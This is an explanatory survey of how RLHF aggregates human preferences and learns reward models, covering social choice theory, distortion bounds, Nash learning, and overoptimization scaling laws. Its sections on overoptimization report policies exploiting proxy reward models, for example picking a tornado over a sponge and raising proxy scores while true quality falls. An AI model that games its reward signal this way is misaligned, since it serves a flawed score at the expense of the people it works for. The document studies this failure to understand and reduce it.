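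The assumption of fixed strategies is more debatable. Zhao and colleagues support it with findings that reasoning behaviours already appear in models before this kind of training, and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. They also acknowledge that how post-training works is actively debated. If post-training can create new strategies, the theorem describes only part of what it does.

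To test whether annotators penalise a useful strategy in practice, the researchers took 50 reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one direct and one that backtracked to check or correct earlier steps. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, played the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs, whether it received InstructGPT's labelling instructions or only a brief request to pick the better response. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the experiment left out cases where backtracking would have fixed a wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether annotators would prefer direct answers across a full dataset.

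### Asking people how much they care

A little information about strength of preference can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding questions about strength can keep the shortfall within a constant factor, regardless of the number of strategies, m. The number of added questions grows only with the square of log m. They also suggest telling annotators to call a tie unless one response is much better, which works when success is close to all-or-nothing.

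*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related impossibility result about trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, worth 100 units, while another improves the wording on two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, even though the first adds more value overall. The result concerns a single developer's preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement between people.

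Training makes such trade-offs even if no one chose them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it started on 27 of them, even though the overall loss fell.

In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how strongly people prefer a response from how often they choose it over another. But almost everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements would look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would make the same choice.

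Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. On held-out data, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage may come from the units, because ordinary Bradley–Terry scores are not amounts of money. Models trained on the amounts also scored higher on preference benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, and this is stronger evidence that the amounts help.

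The paper's other argument against Bradley–Terry is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts do not follow the logistic distribution they say the model implies. But Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise in each choice is logistic, and the true differences between responses could have any distribution.

No money changed hands, so labellers lost nothing by exaggerating. To make the amounts comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's figures by that labeller's standard deviation. This is reasonable when all the labellers are estimating what one developer wants, but when they are expressing their own interests, it assumes that they all have about the same amount at stake.

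### One score for people who disagree

When annotators disagree, RLHF still fits a single reward model to their pooled choices. To isolate what pooling does, suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the best-fitting scores then satisfy

Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

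Here z is a response drawn at random from the comparison pool. The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the share that the reward model predicts it will win. If y wins more often than predicted, raising r(y) reduces the loss, so fitting stops only when the two sides match. The right side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

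The derivation holds for any mixture of people, whether or not they share the same utilities, and even if none of them agrees with the fitted scores. Without a KL limit, the optimal policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

With only two responses, the Borda winner is the one that wins more than half of the comparisons. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A by 0.2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 0.8. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20. Which response wins depends on k, the sharpness of people's choices:

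| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A choose A | 55% | 88% |
| People who prefer B choose B | 69% | 99.97% |
| A's share of all comparisons | 45.4% | 52.9% |

When choices are noisy, RLHF picks B, the response with the higher average utility. It switches to A when choices become sharper, at about k = 8.

Noise helps here because people are more likely to choose against their preference when they care less. For a small utility difference d, the chance of choosing A, σ(k · d), is close to 1/2 + k · d/4. A's overall share is then about 1/2 plus k/4 times the average utility difference, which is the quantity the developer wants to know. As k grows, the curve flattens because the chance of a choice cannot exceed 100%. People who care a great deal already choose B nearly every time, while those with mild preferences become almost as consistent.

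Random error in people's choices can reduce target error, but noisier choices require more labels. In this example, distinguishing B's lead from sampling error at the usual 95% level takes about 450 comparisons at k = 1 and about 38,000 at k = 0.1.

The noise also has to vary with the difference in utility between the two responses. An annotator who clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the stakes, reveals nothing about the strength of their preferences. Zhao and colleagues analyse a version of Bradley–Terry in which people choose a response with probability equal to its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then produce the same choice probabilities as 0.09 and 0.03, so a high-stakes query looks the same as a low-stakes one. The researchers prove that the shortfall here can grow at least in proportion to m, the number of strategies.

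Calling A the wrong choice assumes that average utility is the right goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that goal with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that both individuals' and society's preferences over risky prospects meet standard conditions of rationality. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

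Someone who cares about equality could reject this conclusion. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average utility, but the first scores higher if utilities are multiplied instead of added. Supporters of majority rule could also defend choosing A in the 60–40 example by arguing that nobody can reliably compare how strongly different people feel.

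### How much utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method attains. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that average utility could have been five times as high in the worst case. The analysis restricts everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 and gives everyone the same k.

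If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited people. This is close to k/2 when k is large. If people supply more than one comparison each, the limit still applies to a broad class of methods that includes RLHF, though a method that used the patterns within each person's answers might beat it.

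The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. At k = 10, suppose 4.8% of people get utility 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 95.2% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group always chooses the special response, while the large group chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so comparisons between any two responses split 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other response, but nobody could detect this difference from the data.

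Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most D(k)², and of at least about k when k is large.

| Sharpness k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the result with k = 4.6 and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The severity of the problem depends heavily on k. At k = 1, even RLHF's worst case loses less than 15% of the available utility. As people's choices approach perfect consistency, these bounds grow without limit, and the analysis approaches the error-free comparisons that Zhao and colleagues study.

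### Nash learning and the KL limit

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, rather than giving each response a score. Two policies then play a game in which each generates a response, and the one people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In practice, developers approach the equilibrium through self-play, training the policy against earlier versions of itself.

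Because both players have the same options, neither has an advantage at equilibrium. The Nash policy therefore wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, π*. Gölz and colleagues turn this fact into a guarantee by using an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ( k(u − v) ) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4) · u − (σ(k) − 1/2) · v

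Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and v their utility from π*'s response. The left side is at least zero when averaged over people and responses, so (k/4) · U(π_Nash) is at least (σ(k) − 1/2) · U(π*). Rearranging, U(π*) is at most D(k) times U(π_Nash). Nash learning therefore achieves the best guarantee any method can offer from one comparison per person.

The guarantee still holds when both policies have to stay near the reference model. For RLHF, such a limit can make matters far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with k. A version of their example with k = 10 shows how:

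| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the remaining person | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of comparisons won against C | 0.06% | 0.10% | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. Both nearly always lose, but B loses slightly less often, because one person in a thousand strongly prefers it. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A's average utility is 100 times higher.

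Without a KL limit this mistake is harmless, since the policy moves to C, which has both the highest reward and the highest utility. But suppose the reference model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. A moderate KL limit lets the policy shift entirely to A or entirely to B, but doesn't let it produce C often enough to matter. RLHF then moves the policy to B, while Nash learning compares A and B directly and moves it to A, which wins 73% of the time.

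Under the earlier breakdown, this loss is target error, because exactly optimising the true utility under the same limit would have led to A. But the error causes no loss until the KL limit rules out C. A developer could avoid the loss by loosening the limit, collecting more comparisons between A and B, or changing the aggregation method.

It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF runs this risk. The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model tends to give. Developers often draw comparisons from the reference model itself, and in that case Gölz and colleagues prove only the milder lower bound of about k. A mismatch is more likely when a developer uses another model's preference data.

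If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed k. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning doesn't recover strengths of preference that the comparisons don't record. In the 60–40 example at k = 10, it also picks A unless a KL limit prevents this, because A wins 52.9% of the time. It also picks strategy A in Zhao and colleagues' example, because A beats each rival on two queries out of three.

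Nash learning handles circular preferences better than a single reward score does. Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single score cannot represent this circle, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same score. Training on that score leaves the policy the same as the reference model, even if the reference model strongly favours one response. Without a KL limit, Nash learning gives each response a third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such circles in human preference data, and notes that Nash learning has to mix responses whenever none beats all the others. This mixing may be a drawback for developers who want consistent answers.

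### What voting theory reveals about reward models

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are simple requirements that a fair or sensible rule should meet. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that training losses are voting rules, even if their designers didn't think of them that way. This means researchers can test reward models against the same axioms.

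One axiom says that adding a near-copy of an existing option should not change the outcome. The Borda count violates it. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats both rivals for 60 people and scores 120 points. B beats B′ for everyone and A for 40 people, which gives it 140 points and the victory. (This reversal requires people to notice reliably that B′ is worse.)

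Language models often produce paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions in a dataset may reflect sampling more than anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It needs a good measure of similarity, which is hard to define because changing one word can reverse an answer's meaning. Exact copies don't affect the Nash method, but near-copies can.

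Unanimity is a more basic requirement: if everyone prefers one response to another, it should receive the higher score. A reward model that can give each response any score always satisfies this. But Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can violate it, and say that later work extended the result to richer models. Raising the score of the response everyone prefers means changing weights that also affect many other scores, so the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may rank the unanimous pair wrongly. In the earlier breakdown this would be estimation error, because a more flexible reward model would fix it.

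Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. A 60–40 split then becomes a unanimous win in the data, and the fitted scores rank responses by how many other responses they beat instead of by how many votes they receive. This can remove careless errors, but it also discards the margins, the only evidence of how strong the preferences are.

### Separate scores for people and groups

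Another solution is distributional preference learning, proposed in 2023, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the response, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

Personalised reward models estimate a separate score for each user. Training one from scratch for every person would take far too much data, so many methods learn a small number of shared reward functions and describe each person by a set of weights:

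r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · v_1(x, y) + … + w_iK · v_K(x, y)

The functions v might capture tastes such as brevity or warmth, but training does not guarantee that they will be easy to interpret. After fixing these functions, a developer needs to estimate only K weights for each new person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites evidence that about ten comparisons can be enough.

Personal scores solve the aggregation problem only when each user can receive a different answer, and a model that moderates a forum has to make one decision for everyone. Freedman proposes that a jury of personal reward models rank the candidate responses and vote. The prototype uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes, because adding near-copies of a response does not change the outcome. In tests on simulated annotators with values from different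 centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the result, though an open vote allows people to inspect and challenge the rule.

Averaging personal scores instead would give extra weight to people who choose more consistently, because consistent choices produce larger rewards. Someone who cares a little but chooses consistently looks the same as someone who cares a lot but chooses erratically. The distortion bounds avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same k, which may not be true of real annotators.

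Asking each person for more than one comparison can still help to show how strong their preferences are. If a population splits 50–50 on a single comparison, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal camps may feel strongly. A second comparison from each person helps to distinguish these cases, because indifferent people contradict themselves far more often than committed people do. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. They add that response times can also indicate how strong a preference is.

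If people know that their feedback works like a vote, some may misreport their preferences to get their way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes work on learning methods that reduce the benefit of misreporting. Questions about how strongly people prefer an answer may be more vulnerable than simple comparisons, since anyone can exaggerate how much they care.

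A policy that responds to a user's group is a middle option between one score for everyone and one for each person. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mixture of the two responses yields an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that knows each user's group can reach 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as nurses and Spanish speakers. Training separately for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each with little data. Their algorithm trains one policy instead, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of K, though a very small group still requires a large total sample.

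With unlimited data, the policy guarantees each group the same distortion D(k) relative to that group's own best fixed policy. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1. The benefit therefore depends on choosing groups whose members want similar things, and people in the same demographic category may not.

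### How close real preferences come to the worst case

Since ordinary preference datasets don't record utilities, Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and evaluated the resulting policies on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with the group-based method. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group got about 78% of the utility that its own best policy would have provided.

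That loss is noticeable, but far smaller than in the exponential cases. The ratings were real, but the researchers simulated the comparisons, so the study cannot show how consistently people choose. Four coffees also allow far fewer unusual combinations of preferences than the possible answers to an open question.

Evidence about language model responses is more indirect. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, when only the most widely accepted of three responses to each prompt was kept, the response in position A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. Counting every acceptance gave A 212, B 220 and C 193. A's lead in the first count may come mostly from how ties were broken, so the difference between the counts may not show that choosing one winner hides broad support for the alternatives. With three judges per prompt, there must have been many ties. If people had accepted responses at random at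 the study's overall rate and ties had gone to the earlier letter, A would have won about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19.

The same paper cites better evidence that real populations are divided. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. The privileges were supported by 73% of Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A near-even national split can hide large differences between groups, though the percentages don't show how much each side had at stake.

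Some apparent disagreement also comes from people answering inconsistently, so Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. To estimate how much pooling harms a real RLHF system, researchers would need repeated comparisons from the same people and a separate measure of how strongly they care about the outcome.

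## Learning a reward model from limited data

Reward models would make mistakes even if annotators judged perfectly and agreed on everything. People can compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model might produce, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. The resulting loss is the estimation error in the earlier breakdown.

A reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still mislead training, because optimisation selects for the highest scores and some of those are mistakes. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it wildly overrates one response in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely drops. If a developer uses it to pick the best of ten responses, the chance that an overrated one is among them is 1%, but with 1,000 responses the chance rises to 63%.

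In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to choose among its answers. From ten answers, the reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored the tornado far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), while a much larger model standing in for the human scored it far below (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are erratic, though. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked a passable one about potholes, so the pattern only becomes clear in averages over many prompts.

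### The gold-reward simulation

Tracking human approval throughout optimisation would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao and colleagues instead replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels.

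In most experiments, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They ran PPO without a KL penalty because adding one had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

The gold model supplies both the labels and the final grades, so both measure the same thing. Nearly every failure therefore comes from estimation error in the reward model or from the optimiser's response to that error. The simulation leaves out annotators who are careless, are misled or disagree with each other.

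### Where the gold score peaks

In these experiments the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and often fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be coefficients fitted to the results. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b how quickly the gains fade and reverse. The peak lies where the slope is zero:

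| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2b d | a − b − b log d |
| d at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would require picking the best of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because every update moves the policy further from where it started.

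The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A response whose proxy score is z units above average then has an expected gold score of

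z · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

above average. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the gold scores, a response that looks 3 units better is really 2.4 units better on average. Noise of this kind makes the gains disappointing but never reverses them. A reversal requires errors of another sort, such as errors that grow as responses become less like those in the data. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of b to unfamiliar responses, and interpret noise as the reason why a is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

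PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too high or too low for another.

Something similar happens with labels from real people. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a human preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. Both halves came from the same annotators, so a bias the annotators shared would have raised both scores. Estimation error better explains the gap between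 the scores, and the gap probably understates that error, because two similar reward models are likely to share some mistakes.

### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger proxy reward models made overoptimisation less severe. When Gao and colleagues trained proxies on 90,000 comparisons, b fell smoothly as the number of parameters increased. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for every proxy size, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller b. In the best-of-n formula, halving b without changing a doubles both the highest gold score and the value of d at which it occurs.

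A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

More labels also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold with much less data. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be specific to this set-up. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on far more comparisons than this.

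To find out whether small datasets just gave the proxy too little training, Gao and colleagues trained it on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one. The test loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, and the gold score did not change. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially. New labels therefore helped more than repeated ones, though the difference may be smaller at other dataset sizes, because the researchers deliberately chose sizes on either side of the threshold.

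A developer can improve a reward model by enlarging it or by buying more labels, and it would help to compare the two options before training a policy. The researchers suspected that reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the number of labels used to train them, but found only weak evidence for this.

### How many labels a KL budget can use

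The 2022 study did not produce a formula for the effect of data, because a and b varied less neatly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. It says that the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

√( min{ log M, KL } )

where M is the number of comparisons and KL is the largest divergence that the developer allows.

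The formula comes from a deliberately simple model of language. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs for comparison without knowing any rewards, and the starting policy picks suitable responses without regard to quality. Aouad and colleagues prove that, however the developer uses the labels, the average gain cannot exceed

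s · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

This bound combines two limits. The first comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of N independent normal values is about s√(2 log N) above average, so this limits the gain to about s√(2 log(2pM)). The second limit comes from the KL budget. Picking the best of N candidates produces a divergence of at most log N, so a budget of KL allows a choice among about e^KL candidates, which gives a gain of about s√(2 KL).

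The researchers also show how to come close to this bound by comparing every pair within a fixed set of responses. This takes about m²/2 comparisons for m responses, which in effect halves log M, so the guaranteed gain can be lower than the upper bound by a factor of up to √2.

Suppose that p is 1% and a developer has 100,000 comparisons. The labels can then support a divergence of about log 2,001, or 7.6. If the current limit is 4, the developer should optimise harder, because raising the limit to 7.6 increases the largest possible gain by 38%, while more labels would add nothing. If the limit is already 20, only more labels can help. Doubling their number raises the largest possible gain by about 4%, and collecting ten times as many raises it by 14%.

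To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward simulation with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to choose from. For each proxy size, they fitted a straight line to the peak scores plotted against √(log M).

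The researchers report that their law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores (R²) when labels are error-free. When they drew labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the law explained 94.7% to 96.3%.

Each line has two adjustable coefficients and only ten points, so a high R² is less impressive. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker and comes mostly from the two larger proxies, where √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M with error-free labels.

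The experiment also added data only by increasing the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it cannot show whether a developer with a fixed set of prompts would benefit as much from comparing more responses to them. Instead of training policies, the researchers used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

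The 2022 formula describes how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point with one particular reward model, including the fall after the peak. The 2026 formula gives the best score that a given amount of data can support, and it levels off instead of falling. It doesn't fall because the proof gives an average score to every response that nobody has compared, so none of them can be ranked best by mistake. Real reward models extrapolate to such responses and sometimes overrate them.

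For best-of-n, both formulas could be right if, as data grew, a stayed constant and b shrank in proportion to 1/√(log pM). The peak would then lie at a divergence proportional to log pM, in line with the newer theory's recommendation. Nobody has tested this, because the published fits cover the peak's height but not its position. The value of p is also unknown for real language models, so developers cannot yet use the law to set a KL budget.

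### When training leaves the data behind

The Gaussian model leaves out the main reason for having a reward model, which is that labels on some responses carry information about others. How well this works depends on how closely the responses produced in training resemble the ones that people compared. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's data, a change called distribution shift. InstructGPT was exposed to it because most of its comparisons came from before reinforcement learning.

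Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, and the reference model rarely writes more than 200. A reward model that could only learn a linear relationship between length and quality would score longer answers higher at every length. That is a good approximation for the reference model's answers, and a million more labels on similar answers would not change it. But once the policy starts writing 500-word answers, the reward model would score them above 300-word answers, which are better.

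*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the general result for reward models that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Unlimited comparisons of the reference model's responses would train such a model to approximate preferences as well as it can on those responses, but usually not on a later policy's responses. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

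Estimation error can therefore come from more than a shortage of data. A more flexible reward model would reduce the problem if some of the labelled answers were long enough for it to learn that extra length eventually stops helping. Otherwise, the developer needs labels on different responses or a way to make better use of its existing labels.

### Fresh labels and better-chosen pairs

The most direct remedy is to stop training from time to time, have people compare the current policy's responses, and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer divides a total distance d into t rounds with fresh labels for each, and that a and b are the same in every round. Each round covers d/t and adds (d/t)(a − b log(d/t)) to the gold score, so the total is

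d(a − b log d + b log t)

The fresh labels add b · d · log t, which is about 1.4 · b · d with four rounds. They help by limiting how far the policy strays from the latest data, but they do not reduce the noise that lowers a.

This result is derived, not measured. If it held without limit, t rounds could raise the highest achievable gold score t-fold, because each round would add the same gain again. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Under the 2026 law, by contrast, collecting four times as many comparisons in a single batch raises the largest possible gain by only about 9% in the earlier example with 100,000 comparisons. Even if four rounds achieved only a small part of their theoretical benefit, the timing of label collection could matter more than the number of labels.

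A developer can also choose more carefully which pairs to label. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) represent each response as a list of numerical features taken from a language model. Each comparison gives the reward model information about the difference between two lists. Their algorithm, APO, selects for labelling the prompt and pair of responses whose difference earlier comparisons have covered least.

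They also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a loss that does not shrink. In their example, all prompts but one give the reward model the same information, and training on them makes it misrank the two responses to the remaining prompt. If there are many more prompts than labels, random selection will probably miss that prompt.

However, the proof measures the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss can be tiny. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the loss is 9.2 units on the exceptional prompt but less than 0.001 on average. Random selection is therefore a serious problem if the rare prompts are dangerous, but it may do little harm in ordinary use. Das and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, APO's worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

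In experiments, APO needed far fewer comparisons than random selection. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone with GPT-2, using a pool of 5,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained with 10% of the pool chosen by APO beat one trained with 40% chosen at random about 60% of the time. On a dialogue task with a 2-billion-parameter model, APO again won about 60% of the time, with 2,000 comparisons for each method.

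The dialogue test somewhat favoured APO because the researchers filled the dataset with pairs of similar quality, where random selection is more likely to waste labels. Both tests also used classifiers or reward models in place of human judges. Real annotators may find the unusual pairs that APO selects harder to judge, which would reduce the saving.

### Getting more from existing labels

If new labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to the old comparisons that best resemble the policy's current behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by

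w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x) ]

where π is the current policy. If the policy has become three times as likely to give each of the two responses, their comparison counts nine times as much. In the example about length, this would give the few long answers in the dataset more influence as the policy began to write longer ones. With enough data, the reweighted loss matches the loss that new comparisons of the current policy's responses would have given.

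In practice, a few comparisons can receive very large weights and dominate the fit. The researchers therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one millionth into 0.986. They also retrain the reward model only once or twice in their main experiments, because retraining it after every update would take too much computation.

In the tests, an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared each policy's responses with the dataset's reference responses. The table shows how often the policies won. The largest model used GRPO, a relative of PPO, and the others used PPO.

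| Policy and task | Standard training | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. Only the result in the first row is an average of several runs.

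Much of the improvement may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the corrected reward model. At each stage, the method starts measuring the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single run with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues made this change without correcting the reward model, and the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. When they tried different ways of flattening the weights, results varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, so differences of a few points between single runs may be due to chance. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match the full method.

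The reward model itself can also be made less dependent on accidental patterns in the data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with an information bottleneck. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S its compressed form and Y the annotator's preference. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The compressed form should therefore keep what predicts the preference and discard other details of the text, with λ setting the balance.

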